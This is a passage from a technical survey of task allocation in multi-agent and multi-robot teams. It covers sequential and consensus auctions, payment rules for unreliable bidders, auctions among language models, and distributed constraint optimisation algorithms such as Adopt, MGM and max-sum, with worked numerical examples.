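The running times are out of date, but in Sandholm's experiments, a search that also estimated what the unallocated items could still contribute was about a hundred times faster than plain depth-first search.

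### Bidding on one item at a time

A team can avoid winner determination by auctioning single items in sequence and letting each agent's bids depend on what it has already won. Koenig, Tovey and colleagues studied this approach in *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination* (2006), for robots that must visit a set of targets with the least total travel. In each round, every robot bids the distance that each remaining target would add to its route. The robot with the lowest bid wins that target, and the robots recalculate their bids for the next round.

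In known terrain, the total distance is at most twice the optimum. The proof assumes that the distance between two points is the same for all robots and in both directions, and that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The worst case that Koenig and colleagues found was 1.5 times the optimum. For example, two robots stand at positions 0 and 2 on a line, with targets at 1 and 3. Each robot should take the target to its right, for a total distance of 2. In the first round, however, both robots bid 1 for the target at 1, and the robot at 2 may win the tie. Going on from 1 to 3 then adds only 2 to its route, while the other robot would have to travel 3, so the same robot also wins the target at 3 and the total distance is 3.

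Auctioning all the targets at once, with a separate bid for each, has no such guarantee. For example, ten targets might lie in a row, 1 unit apart, with ten robots each 100 units from its own nearest target. Each robot wins one target and the team travels 1,000 units in total, although one robot could have visited all ten by travelling 109 units.

The guarantee for sequential auctions depends on the geometry of travel and doesn't hold for roles in general. In the pipeline example, B wins the digger role first with the lowest single bid, 30. D then wins the loader role for 35 and A the welder role for 40, for a total of 105. C can't take part because its only offer is for a pair of roles. After winning the welder role, A could also dig for an extra 20, but B already has the digger role.

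Letting agents bid for items that others have already won can correct some of these mistakes. Rossano and colleagues use this method for their search and debris-clearing robots. Their auction accepts only one bid at a time, since two bids that each look beneficial may help less when combined. In the pipeline example, A could take over the digging from B for 20, lowering the total from 105 to 95. Reaching 90 would still require C's bid for the pair.

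Sequential auctions remain attractive because they are fast and need only simple bids. *Auction-Based Task Allocation with Energy-Conscientious Trajectory Optimization for AMR Fleets* (2026) applies one to fleets of mobile robots that carry loads. Each robot bids the energy it would use to drive empty to the pick-up point and then carry the load to its destination. New tasks go at the end of the robot's schedule, so each bid takes only a short calculation. With 10 robots and 100 tasks, the auction needs about 50,000 of these calculations.

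Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues analysed bidding rules for several other team objectives in *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing*. The choice of rule matters because a team can finish earlier by spreading the work out, but may save fuel by leaving some robots idle.

### Consensus-based bundle auctions

Sequential auctions work without a central auctioneer if every robot hears every bid. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), in which robots need to exchange messages only with their neighbours. Each robot builds an ordered list of tasks, called a bundle, by repeatedly adding the task that increases its score the most, provided its bid beats the highest one it knows of. The robots then exchange their records of who has bid what. A robot that learns of a higher bid for one of its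 tasks gives up that task and all the tasks it added afterwards, because their scores depended on the earlier ones. It then adds tasks again, and the process repeats until the robots agree.

Despite its name, CBBA has each robot bid on single tasks rather than whole bundles, basing each bid on the tasks already in its bundle. It guarantees at least half the highest possible total score, but only if having other tasks never makes a further task more valuable to a robot. Roles that are worth more together break this condition, as when having the welder role makes the digger role more valuable to A. Robots with such scores may keep overturning each other's claims without reaching agreement.

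| Method | What agents bid on | How the winner emerges | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial auction | any set of items | search over all bids | the best combination of the bids received |
| Parallel single-item auctions | each item separately | best bid for each item | none |
| Sequential single-item auction | one item, given those already won | best bid in each round | at most twice the shortest total distance |
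| CBBA | one item, given those in the bundle | agreement through messages | at least half the highest total score |

In *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), satellites' scores for observation tasks don't always meet the condition, so the satellites adjust, or "warp", their bids so that the process still reaches agreement. The satellites also couldn't use CBBA's original stopping rule, because waiting for several rounds without new messages would have taken longer than the schedule allowed.

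CBBA's guarantee is also much weaker when the aim is to minimise total travel. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by bringing back a limited form of bidding on sets. Every robot first links each task to its nearest neighbour, which divides the tasks into groups. The robots then bid for whole groups or parts of them, and can take these from each other. In 4,000 simulated worlds with 5 to 20 robots, their routes were typically about 3% longer than the optimum, while CBBA's were about 19% to 23% longer. The robots needed no central search, because they considered only a few groups instead of every possible set. But all the robots were identical and could always communicate, and neither is true of many real teams.

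Lost messages can severely disrupt a consensus auction. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) gave four robots ten targets to divide before setting off. An asynchronous version of CBBA produced a complete, stable assignment in 98 of 100 trials with perfect communication, but in only 9 when half the messages were lost. Two other methods succeeded in all 100 trials under both conditions. In one of them, every robot runs the Hungarian method on the same data. Message loss couldn't affect it in this test because all the robots knew the starting positions and targets, so they exchanged no messages.

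The difference was much smaller in full missions, where the robots kept reassigning targets as they moved. Across 24 conditions with lost messages, the longest route averaged about 27 steps with the CBBA version and 24.5 with the best method. Frequent reassignment therefore corrected many of the errors, although the robots sometimes visited the same target twice.

Other variants extend CBBA to different kinds of teamwork:

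- Whitten, Choi and colleagues, in *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, handle tasks that are worth doing only if another task is also assigned, or only at a certain time relative to it. A robot can bid optimistically, before anyone has taken the other task, or wait until someone has.
- The consensus-based grouping algorithm assigns tasks that need more than one agent, as *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains in its survey of the field.
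- Guillet, Grand and Lesire let agents bid on behalf of others, so a human operator can control as much or as little of the assignment as needed.

### Which uncertainties auctions cover

Hunsberger and Grosz's auction is best at handling uncertainty about agents' prior commitments. Agents account for these commitments in the prices and time limits they bid, and keep the rest of their schedules private. But agents from different firms may ask for more than their true costs.

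The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule can remove the incentive to exaggerate by making a winner's payment independent of its own bid. To find C's payment in the pipeline example, the auctioneer solves the problem again without C, which gives a total of 95. The auctioneer then subtracts A's winning bid of 40 and pays C the remaining 55, though C asked for 50. A higher bid would not have increased that payment, and a bid above 55 would have lost C the job. But the rule can't set a payment for A, because nobody else offered to weld.

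The auction relies on bidders to judge whether they can do the work. The auctioneer sees only the price, so a careless welder who asks for 39 beats a careful one who asks for 40.

The original auction also doesn't account for task uncertainty, since it starts from one known request. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) identifies tasks that appear or change during a mission as one of the main difficulties for CBBA too. Teams can hold another auction when something changes. Koenig and colleagues' robots do this when one of them finds its route blocked, but each time they bid as if they now knew the whole terrain. They therefore never choose a less efficient route because it would be easier to change later.

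Observation uncertainty affects the auction if bids get lost, as in Lott and Honary's trials. It also affects the work afterwards. Hunsberger and Grosz's schedule ensures a suitable time to fill the ditch after the welding, but the auction gives the digger no way to find out that the welding is late.

The auction makes an initial assignment without accounting for the chance that an agent will fail. Suppose C finishes its work only half the time, while A and D never fail. The auctioneer would still choose C to save 5, because the bids don't include a probability of success. Some later auctions take this probability into account, for example by making payments depend on success.

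## Auctions with unreliable bidders

Suppose a task is worth 100 to a team. Agent A would spend 30 on it and succeeds half the time, while agent B would spend 50 and succeeds nine times out of ten. Both spend the money even if they fail. An auction that accepts the lowest price picks A, but the expected gain (the chance of success times 100, minus the cost) is 20 with A and 40 with B. The team should choose B, but it needs to know how reliable each agent is to do so.

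### Paying for results

If the auctioneer asks agents how reliable they are, an agent that wants the job has a reason to exaggerate. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule doesn't prevent this if it relies on their answers. Suppose A claims that it never fails, which raises its stated expected gain to 70 and wins it the job. Under the rule, A receives the 100 it is supposed to produce minus the 40 that the team could have gained from B. A therefore gets 60 whether or not it succeeds and makes a profit of 30, while the team pays 60 for work with an expected value of 50.

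In *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) solve this by making the payment depend on the outcome. The auctioneer still chooses the agent with the highest stated expected gain. If the agent succeeds, it receives the full value of the task minus the expected gain from the best alternative agent. If it fails, it pays the auctioneer a fine equal to the alternative agent's expected gain.

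In the example, B receives 100 − 20 = 80 if it succeeds and pays 20 if it fails. Its expected profit is 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 20 − 50 = 20. If A overstated its reliability to win, it would receive 60 if it succeeded and pay 40 if it failed, for an expected loss of 20.

An agent's report affects whether it wins, but not the amounts it then receives or pays. Its expected profit from winning is its true expected gain minus the best alternative's expected gain. This is 40 − 20 = 20 for B and 20 − 40 = −20 for A, so only the agent that is the best choice expects to profit from winning.

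The rule also moves all the risk to the winner. The team gets 20 either way, from 100 − 80 if B succeeds and from the fine if B fails. B earns 30 nine times out of ten and loses 70 otherwise. Porter and colleagues assume that agents are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average profit. If B gave each unit of loss the weight of four units of gain, the job would be worth 0.9 × 30 − 4 × 0.1 × 70 = −1 to it. B would stay out of the auction, and the team would have to use A.

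The rule also assumes that agents know their own chances of success, that their failures are independent, and that they make a full effort. Fines discourage agents from lying about their chances, but can't correct an honest mistake in advance. If B sincerely believes that it succeeds nine times out of ten but actually succeeds six times, it still wins the job and then loses 10 on average. The team still gets its 20, but the true expected gain from giving the job to B is only 10, when it would have been 20 with A.

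### Tasks that need each other

If the values of several tasks add up, the auctioneer can apply the rule to each task separately. But the value of one role in a team often depends on another, as when a scout is of little use without a transport. Porter and colleagues give the example of two tasks that are worth 3 together and nothing separately. One agent can do the first task and another can do the second, both at no cost and without ever failing. If either agent were missing, the team would get nothing, so under the rule the team pays each of them 3, or 6 in total for work worth 3.

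No other payment rule fully solves this problem. With at least two agents and two tasks, no rule can simultaneously always produce the best assignment, make honesty each agent's best policy whatever the others report, and leave neither the agents nor the auctioneer with an expected loss. The team's owner can keep the other properties by covering the auctioneer's losses.

Tasks that must happen in order cause a further difficulty, because a modified version of the rule then makes honesty an agent's best policy only if the others are honest too. Suppose a parcel is worth 20 if it arrives. Agent 1 can carry it alone by a route that works one time in ten, or carry it halfway and hand it to agent 2. Each half of the shared route works half the time and each attempted leg costs 1, so the shared route is better. Under the modified rule, agent 2 receives 18 if the parcel arrives and pays a fine of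 2 if it doesn't, even if agent 1 lost it before the handover. Agent 2 still makes an average profit of 2.5. But if agent 1 has lied and its half of the route never works, agent 2 loses 2 every time, and would have done better to claim that its own half never works.

The auctioneer doesn't need large fines if it can check what each agent spent. It can then refund the winner's costs and give every agent a small share of the net result. With a share of 10%, B would gain 5 if it succeeded and lose only 5 if it failed. A would get the same share without doing any work, so it too would benefit from the auctioneer choosing the best agent. The team would keep 32 of the expected gain of 40, and smaller shares would leave it with more.

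### When others judge an agent's reliability

An agent and its client may disagree about what counts as success. Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2009), in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, describe a film company that can't use a contractor's images, although the contractor thinks they are good enough. The contractor's estimate of its own reliability would mislead the company even if the contractor were honest.

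Their solution is to have all the agents rate one another and combine the ratings into a measure of trust, such as a weighted average. A client that has hired an agent ten times can then also learn from another client's fifty jobs with that agent, and give more weight to ratings from clients with similar standards.

But ratings give agents a new way to cheat, which is to mark down their rivals. In one of the paper's examples, a task is worth 1 and neither of two agents has any costs:

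| | Rating of agent 1 | Rating of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| by agent 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| by agent 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| average | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Agent 2 should get the task. Suppose the auctioneer uses the rule of Porter and colleagues, but ignores the winner's own ratings when estimating how well the alternative agent would have done. If agent 1 rates agent 2 at 0, agent 2's average drops to 0.3 and agent 1 wins. The auctioneer then values the alternative at 0.6, which is agent 2's rating of itself. Agent 1 therefore expects to make 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, whereas an honest rating would have earned it nothing.

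*Trust-Based Mechanism Design*, by Dash, Ramchurn and Jennings, described an auction that chose the cheapest and most successful agents in the long run when it was repeated. The same three researchers acknowledged in the 2009 paper that agents had strong incentives to overstate reliability in this auction, because payments didn't depend on whether the work succeeded. Ramchurn and colleagues later designed payments that remove these incentives. They proved that honest reporting is then best, provided that agents take each other's ratings at face value when they estimate the chance of success.

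Finding the best assignment is NP-complete, and the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of tasks. In 2009, the program took up to a minute for 50 agents and 6 tasks, and hours for 70 agents and 8 tasks.

### Bids from probabilistic plans

Robots with a single owner have no reason to exaggerate their chances of success, but they still need to estimate them. In 2010, Spaan, Gonçalves and Sequeira proposed auctions in which each robot computes its bid from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning model that gives probabilities for the results of actions and for what the robot's sensors will detect. Solving the POMDP gives the robot an action for each state of knowledge and an expected reward, which can serve as its bid.

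Suppose that inspecting a room is worth 100. One robot can drive to a door at a cost of 20, and it believes that the door is open with probability 0.6. It plans to drive there and, if the door is closed, take a detour that costs another 50, so it bids 100 − 20 − 0.4 × 50 = 60. Another robot has a clear route that costs 35, so it bids 65 and wins. If the first robot had assumed the most likely case, an open door, it would have bid 80 and won, although it is the worse choice on average. If a teammate then reports that the door is open, the first robot's bid rises to 80 and it wins a new auction.

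Each robot plans only for its own task, so its bid leaves out how its success or failure affects its teammates. In the helicopter mission, a second scout is valuable mainly because the first may be lost. Planning models of the whole team can include these effects but are much harder to solve.

### Counting the cost of switching

Repeating an auction whenever something changes can keep agents moving between tasks without finishing any. *Market Based Adaptive Resource Allocation for Distributed Rescue Teams* (Airy, Mullen and Yen, 2009) reduces this switching by subtracting the cost of each move from the bids before choosing the winners.

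In one example, a city has one helicopter and one boat after a hurricane. The helicopter is delivering food, which is worth 300, and the boat is helping to repair a levee, which is worth 400. A new team needs to rescue some people, which is worth 500 with the helicopter or 400 with the boat. If moving the helicopter is free, it should switch to the rescue, which raises the total value from 700 to 900. If moving it costs more than 200, it should keep delivering food. A team that gives up a vehicle can bid for another one to finish its task in a different way.

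The researchers tested this with 100 simulated tasks on a grid, where the cost of a move depended on distance. The simulations had one to three vehicles of each type, and a new task arrived every 5, 10 or 15 seconds. They compared their auction with a system that never moved vehicles already in use, and with one that let each team decide whether to give up a vehicle. Over 20 repetitions, the auction achieved the highest total value in every condition. With enough vehicles and a moderate flow of tasks, it came close to an upper limit calculated as if moving were free.

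Its advantage was very small when vehicles were scarce and tasks arrived quickly, because vehicles then switched tasks often and each switch had a cost. The auction accounts for the cost of the current switch but not for the chance that the vehicle may soon switch again. Airy and colleagues suggest factoring in how close a task is to completion, so that a nearly finished delivery would be harder to interrupt. Their test assumed truthful bids and equally reliable vehicles, so it measures the benefit of counting switching costs but not how well the auction handles unreliable bidders.

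### Language models that misjudge themselves

Language models are often overconfident about their answers, so a model can bid honestly and still be mistaken. Fines can't correct this unless the model learns from them. Agora, a system by Zhou and colleagues that auctions the steps of a reasoning problem, corrects each bidder's stated confidence before choosing a winner.

Each model rates its confidence of completing a step from 0 to 1. Agora calibrates this figure using results on similar questions with known answers. If a model that reports 0.9 is right only 60% of the time, the calibrated figure should be about 0.6. The bid is this calibrated confidence, adjusted so that small differences near 1 count for less, minus a penalty for price and slowness. The highest bid wins. The models neither pay nor receive money, so they have nothing to gain by exaggerating.

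For one model, Grok 4.1, calibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.222 to 0.023. The researchers then compared auctions between two models with the better model working alone. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except that SPIQA counts answers above a strict quality threshold:

| Test | Better model alone | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, calibrated |
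|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

With raw confidence, the auction did worse than the single model on four of the five tests. Calibration improved all five results, but some of the gains are weaker than they look. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 90.0% and 93.3% is one problem. On MMLU-Pro, splitting questions into steps raised the single model's score to 70.0% without any auction. The auction scored 71.9% with feedback about which answers were correct and 70.7% without it, so the auction itself added less than a percentage point.

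SPIQA gives the best evidence for the auction, because the steps are fixed in advance and the two models have different strengths. Grok found the right material 85.4% of the time and Qwen 67.3%, but Qwen reasoned better about it. The auction gave Grok 81.1% of the searches and Qwen 32% of the reasoning steps, mostly the harder ones. On those steps, Qwen scored 64.2 and Grok 53.2.

### A market for language-model services

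Agora's operator chooses the models and can test them, but in an open market the agents belong to different companies and many clients want them at once. For such markets, *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a double auction, in which clients bid for service and agents state the payment they want.

The platform predicts the cost, delay and answer quality for each possible pairing of client and agent, and updates its predictions after every job. It uses these predictions to find the assignment with the highest total value to clients minus cost to agents, within each agent's capacity. An exact method does this quickly because each request needs only one agent.

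Each client pays the agent's cost plus the net benefit that other clients lose because of its request. Suppose an agent can take one more request at a cost of 10, and two clients value the service at 50 and 30. The first client wins and pays 10 + (30 − 10) = 30. Overstating its value wouldn't change this price.

Liu and colleagues prove that honest bidding is best for clients, but they assume that agents report their costs honestly. They justify this assumption by having the platform measure how much text each agent processes, a form of the cost checking described above. The platform also predicts quality from past results, so it doesn't need agents' claims about their own reliability.

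Switching agents during a conversation also adds computation, because the new agent has to process the whole conversation again. The current agent's language model can instead reuse intermediate calculations it has stored. The platform includes this saving in its predictions, which gives the current agent an advantage. In a test with multi-turn conversations, the system reused 80.2% of stored calculations, compared with 53.1% for the best of five other methods, and its average cost was 27% lower than that of the cheapest alternative. However, one method responded slightly faster in that test, and another was about 3% cheaper on long documents.

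The researchers also simulated bidders that bid honestly, always bid high, always bid low or bid at random. The honest bidders earned the most over 100 rounds. This confirms that the payment rule works as intended, but it doesn't show that a language model would discover the honest strategy or stick to it.

### Do language models report honestly?

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested this in matching markets without money. Five proposing agents, such as job seekers, had to be paired with five accepting agents, such as companies. Each agent received a list of its own preferences and everyone else's. The proposing agents then submitted rankings, which could differ from their true preferences, and a fixed procedure made the matches. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 trials in each setting.

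Under deferred acceptance, the "stable marriage" procedure that some robot footballers use, proposers can't gain by misreporting. In the two settings with comparable human results, the language models reported truthfully 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people. Under a variant that sometimes rewards misreporting, the models reported truthfully 87% of the time and people about 70%. When proposers took turns choosing in random order, nearly all the models' reports were truthful.

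The models often misreported their preferences under the "Boston" procedure, in which each acceptance is immediately final, so a proposer can lose its second choice by trying for a popular first choice. Misreporting often got them a better partner. This fits the theory, which assumes that agents misreport when it benefits them.

Other results fit less well. Under top trading cycles, a more complicated procedure in which truthful reporting is also the best strategy, Gemini was truthful only about 70% to 90% of the time. Reports were also less truthful when the researchers described the market as allocating jobs instead of school or nursery places, although the underlying problem was the same.

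Language models therefore seem to follow the theory fairly closely when the rules are simple, but an auction designer can't count on this for every model and procedure. Hoshino and colleagues also told the agents their exact preferences, whereas a bidder in an auction with fines would have to estimate its own chance of success. Agora's results show that models do this poorly without calibration. Such an auction would probably need calibration to correct honest errors and outcome-dependent payments to discourage deliberate misreporting.

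### Uncertainty before and after the auction

With outcome-dependent payments, the choice of agent accounts for the chance of failure, but the basic rule allows only one attempt. If there is time for a second, the team can hire B first and turn to A only if B fails, which raises the expected gain from 40 to 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 42. Porter and colleagues note that some of their results still hold when the auctioneer can retry or reassign tasks, although finding the best plan becomes harder.

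Ratings and calibration reduce uncertainty about what an agent can do, but both depend on past results, which may not predict performance on a different kind of work. Agora gained almost nothing on scientific programming, possibly because its calibration data for code came from programming competitions.

Observation uncertainty causes trouble at payment, because the agent may face a fine for work it considers finished unless it and the auctioneer agree on whether the work succeeded. For language models, agreement is easy when the work is a program that either passes or fails its tests, but much harder when it is a written report.

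Airy and colleagues' repeated auctions respond to task uncertainty only after a new task appears, so they don't keep a helicopter free even when another emergency is likely.

Payment rules help most when it is uncertain whether agents will keep their commitments, because the rules can make it worthwhile for agents to reveal their private costs. Fines work against this if they deter cautious agents from bidding, since the auctioneer then learns nothing about those agents' costs.

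## Distributed constraint optimisation

In an auction, agents express how roles interact through their bids. Distributed constraint optimisation represents these interactions directly, as costs that depend on the choices of two or more agents. Each agent makes its own choice and exchanges messages with the agents whose choices affect its costs. Together, without an auctioneer, they look for the combination of choices with the lowest total cost.

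### Variables, domains and costs

Modi, Shen and colleagues, in *An Asynchronous Complete Method for Distributed Constraint Optimization*, define a distributed constraint optimisation problem (DCOP) as follows. Each agent owns a variable, x1 to xn, which only that agent can set. The variable takes its value from a finite set, called its domain. For some pairs of variables, a cost function f_ij, also called a constraint, gives a cost of zero or more for every combination of values. An assignment A gives each variable x_i a value d_i, and its total cost is

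F(A) = Σ f_ij(d_i, d_j),

where the sum covers every pair that has a cost function. The goal is to find the assignment with the lowest F(A). Agents that share a cost function are neighbours, and each agent knows only its own domain and the cost functions it shares.

To write a role assignment this way, let each agent's variable be its role. Take the two agents from the section on capability matching, whose losses were 0 and 1 for A as scout and transport, and 1 and 8 for B. If the team needs one of each, their cost function could be:

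| A's role | B's role | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| scout | scout | 100 |
| scout | transport | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| transport | scout | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| transport | transport | 100 |

The lowest cost is 2, with A as transport and B as scout, the same assignment the Hungarian method gave. But a DCOP can also include interactions that a table of individual scores leaves out. If A flies too slowly to follow B, the designer can add 7 to the cost in the third row, and the best assignment becomes A as scout and B as transport.

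The costs are fixed numbers, although a designer can use averages to allow for the chance of failure. Pairwise costs can't represent the mission with six helicopters, where the expected number of arrivals with k scouts is (6 − k) × (1 − 0.5^k). If the helicopters are identical, any sum of pairwise costs is a quadratic function of k, and this formula isn't quadratic. The designer would need one function of all six choices, with 2^6 = 64 entries. Some later DCOP models include probabilities explicitly, and Nair and Tambe used a constraint method as a baseline for their helicopter planner.

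*Distributed Constraint Optimization for Multiagent Systems* (Modi, 2003) shows that DCOPs are NP-hard by expressing map colouring as a DCOP. Each region is a variable with three possible colours, and each pair of neighbouring regions with the same colour adds 1 to the total cost. A total cost of 0 means that three colours are enough, and deciding whether they are is known to be NP-complete.

### Adopt on four agents

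Adopt, an algorithm by Modi and colleagues, finds an optimal assignment while all the agents work at the same time and send messages only to neighbours. Their example has four agents, each choosing 0 or 1, and four constraints: x1–x2, x1–x3, x2–x3 and x2–x4. Each constraint adds a penalty of 1 if both values are 0, 2 if they differ, and 0 if both are 1. The total penalty is therefore 4 for all zeros and 0 for all ones. The optimum is hard to reach from all zeros because no agent can lower the total by changing only its own value. If only x4 switches to 1, for example, the total rises to 5.

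The agents first arrange themselves in a tree. Here x1 is at the top, x2 is below it, and x3 and x4 are both below x2. Constraints may connect an agent to any agent above or below it, but not to one in a separate branch, so x3 and x4 can search independently.

VALUE messages tell neighbours lower in the tree which value an agent has chosen. COST messages go from an agent to its parent, the agent directly above it, with a lower and an upper bound on the best cost possible in that part of the tree. These bounds depend on the choices made higher up, so each COST message also lists the choices it assumes. The messages can arrive in different orders, but one possible run is:

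1. All four agents choose 0 and send VALUE messages down the tree.
2. x2 calculates that its constraint with x1 costs 1 if it stays at 0 and 2 if it switches. It has heard nothing from below, so it reports a lower bound of 1 and an infinite upper bound. Meanwhile x3 reports a cost of exactly 2 to x2, and x4 reports exactly 1.
3. x1 now knows that choosing 0 costs at least 1. Its lower bound for choosing 1 is still 0, so it switches to 1 and tells x2 and x3.
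4. x2 discards the report from x3, which assumed that x1 was 0, but keeps the one from x4. Its lower bound for 0 is now 3, made up of 2 for differing from x1 and 1 from x4. Its lower bound for 1 is 0, so it switches. x3 also switches, because with x1 at 1 and x2 still at 0, as far as x3 knows, choosing 1 costs 2 instead of 3.
5. x4 hears that x2 has switched and does the same. Both x3 and x4 now report a cost of exactly 0, and x2 passes this on to x1.
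6. x1's lower and upper bounds are both 0, so no assignment can be better. It stops and tells the agents below it to finish.

In step 3, x1 gave up the value 0 without proof that 1 was better. Older methods such as synchronous branch and bound change a value only when the cost exceeds that of the best complete assignment found so far. To make that comparison, agents must add up costs across the whole team, so they take turns and most of them wait. An agent can calculate a lower bound without this total, starting from its own constraints and raising the bound as reports arrive.

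The drawback is that agents may have to return to choices they abandoned too early. Remembering every combination they have tried could take exponential memory, so Adopt keeps only totals and uses them as "backtrack thresholds".

Suppose an agent has a cost of 1 from its own constraints, and the two agents below it report lower bounds of 4 and 6. It reports the total, 11, to its parent. If the parent then changes its value, the agent deletes the two lower bounds because they no longer apply. If the parent later returns to the old value, the parent sends back the 11 as a threshold. After subtracting its own cost, the agent has 10 to divide between the two agents below, but it no longer has the figures that would show how. It might give 10 to the first and 0 to the second, then correct the split to 4 and 6 when the second reports a lower bound of 6. An agent keeps its current value as long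 as its lower bound stays within its threshold, so the team doesn't waste time searching for solutions it has already ruled out.

Adopt needs only modest memory, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of agents. The agents' values are also provisional until the search ends. If these values are roles, a helicopter shouldn't take off just because its variable is currently set to "scout".

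### How fast Adopt runs

Modi and colleagues tested Adopt on random graph-colouring problems with three colours, where the cost was the number of neighbouring pairs with the same colour. They counted cycles. In each cycle, every agent reads its incoming messages and sends replies. To find out where any speed-up came from, they also built a version that searched with lower bounds but let only one agent act at a time.

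| Constraints | Compared with synchronous branch and bound | Compared with the one-at-a-time version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × number of agents | 100 times fewer cycles with 14 agents | 8 times fewer with 40 agents |
| 3 × number of agents | about 10 times fewer with 14 agents | 2.4 times fewer with 25 agents |

Adopt found optimal solutions for 40 agents on the sparser problems, but its advantage was much smaller on the denser ones, probably because more constraints leave fewer independent branches in its tree of agents. If every agent has a constraint with every other, the tree is a single chain and the agents lose much of the benefit of working in parallel.

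A cycle can also take longer in Adopt, because every agent may process several messages. Modi argues that cycles are a fair measure of time if communication takes much longer than computation and the network can carry many messages at once. When he simulated all the agents on one processor, Adopt was still much faster than branch and bound but took about as long as the one-at-a-time version.

A team can save time by accepting a solution whose cost is at most b above the optimum. The agent at the top of the tree sets its threshold to b above its lower bound, and the search stops when the upper bound falls to that level. In the four-agent example, b = 4 would let the team stop with every variable set to 0, although another assignment has a cost of 0. In tests with 18 agents on the denser graphs, b = 5 cut the number of cycles by a factor of 35, to under 200. The solutions were often closer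 to the optimum than b required. With b = 3, Adopt found an optimal solution in 90% of the tests and one with a cost 1 above the optimum in the rest.

### Local search

Methods that prove how good their solutions are can be too slow for large teams, even with an error limit. Bowring, Pearce and colleagues put the practical limit for methods that guarantee the optimum at 20 to 100 agents in *On K-optimal Distributed Constraint Optimization Algorithms* (2008). Local search handles more agents by starting from any assignment and making small improvements.

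When agents change roles simultaneously, each agent's change can undo the benefit of another's. Suppose A and B are both scouts, but the team needs one scout and one transport. Either agent could fix the problem by switching, but if both switch, the team has two transports, and if both switch again, it has two scouts.

The distributed stochastic algorithm (DSA) avoids this by having each agent make an improving change only with some probability. If that probability is 0.8, the chance that exactly one of the two switches is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per round, so they typically need about three rounds. In MGM, each agent tells its neighbours how much it could gain by changing, and only the agent with the largest gain in its neighbourhood changes, so the total never gets worse. MGM-2 also allows pairs of neighbours to change together.

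Local search suits reallocation because agents can continue from their current roles when a cost changes, whereas agents running Adopt have to discard bounds calculated from the old costs. But local search can get stuck, as in the four-agent example, where MGM would never leave the all-zeros assignment.

### How good is a k-optimal assignment?

An assignment is k-optimal if no group of k or fewer agents can improve it by changing their values together. MGM stops at a 1-optimal assignment and MGM-2 at a 2-optimal one. In the four-agent example, the all-zeros assignment is 2-optimal, because even the best change by a pair raises the cost from 4 to 5. It isn't 3-optimal, because x1, x2 and x3 can switch together and lower the cost to 2.

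Jonathan Pearce and Milind Tambe had shown in 2007 that k-optimality guarantees a certain share of the best possible result. Their bound applies to rewards that are never negative, which the team tries to maximise. If every reward depends on two agents, a k-optimal assignment among n agents achieves at least

(k − 1) / (2n − k − 1)

of the optimum. To apply this to the four-agent example, let each constraint's reward be 2 minus its cost. All ones then score 8 and all zeros score 4. The bound for k = 2 guarantees only a fifth of the optimum, although all zeros achieve half.

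The guarantee weakens as teams grow. With k = 3, it is 12.5% for ten agents and about 1% for a hundred. Bowring and colleagues improved it for cases where the designer knows the range of possible rewards. If the smallest reward is at least half the largest, the guarantee for ten agents rises from 12.5% to 56.25%. Most of that 56.25% comes from the narrow range of rewards, because any assignment achieves at least 50% under this condition.

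If some combinations of roles are forbidden, a k-optimal assignment can be unusable because it contains one. The search may never reach a permitted assignment if doing so requires more than k agents to change roles at once. Bowring and colleagues therefore derive guarantees only for problems where the forbidden combinations link groups of at most k agents.

They also extended MGM and MGM-2 to agents with limited budgets for things such as travel. If two neighbours' planned changes would together exceed an agent's budget, that agent blocks one of them. In simulations with 1,000 agents, an average of six links per agent and a budget of 10, single changes took about 30 message cycles and changes by pairs took 483. The final utilities differed by less than 2% when each budget limit involved only two agents, but changes by pairs gave much better results when the limits involved up to three, four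 or five agents.

### Max-sum

Max-sum lets agents consider the consequences of each value before choosing one. *Conditional Max-Sum for Asynchronous Multiagent Decision Making* (2025) describes it as message passing in a network with one node for each variable and one for each reward function. Each function sends each of its variables a list of the best result possible for each value. The variable replies to each function with the sum of the lists from its other functions. Finally, each agent picks the value with the highest total.

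The same method works with costs if agents minimise the total. In the four-agent example, the constraint between x2 and x4 gives x2 a cost of 1 for choosing 0, because x4 will then also choose 0, and no cost for choosing 1. x2 therefore accounts for x4's best reply, whereas in MGM it assumes that x4 will keep its current value.

Max-sum finds the optimum if the network has no loops. But x1, x2 and x3 form a loop, so information from x2 can travel round it, return to x2 and be counted as new evidence, and the messages may never converge. Damped max-sum reduces this problem by mixing each new message with the previous one.

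### Passing roles as tokens

In large teams, the rule that only one agent may take a role links all the agents that could fill that role, which creates a very dense network of constraints. Paul Scerri, Alessandro Farinelli, Steven Okamoto and Milind Tambe proposed LA-DCOP (low-communication approximate DCOP) in 2005 to address this problem.

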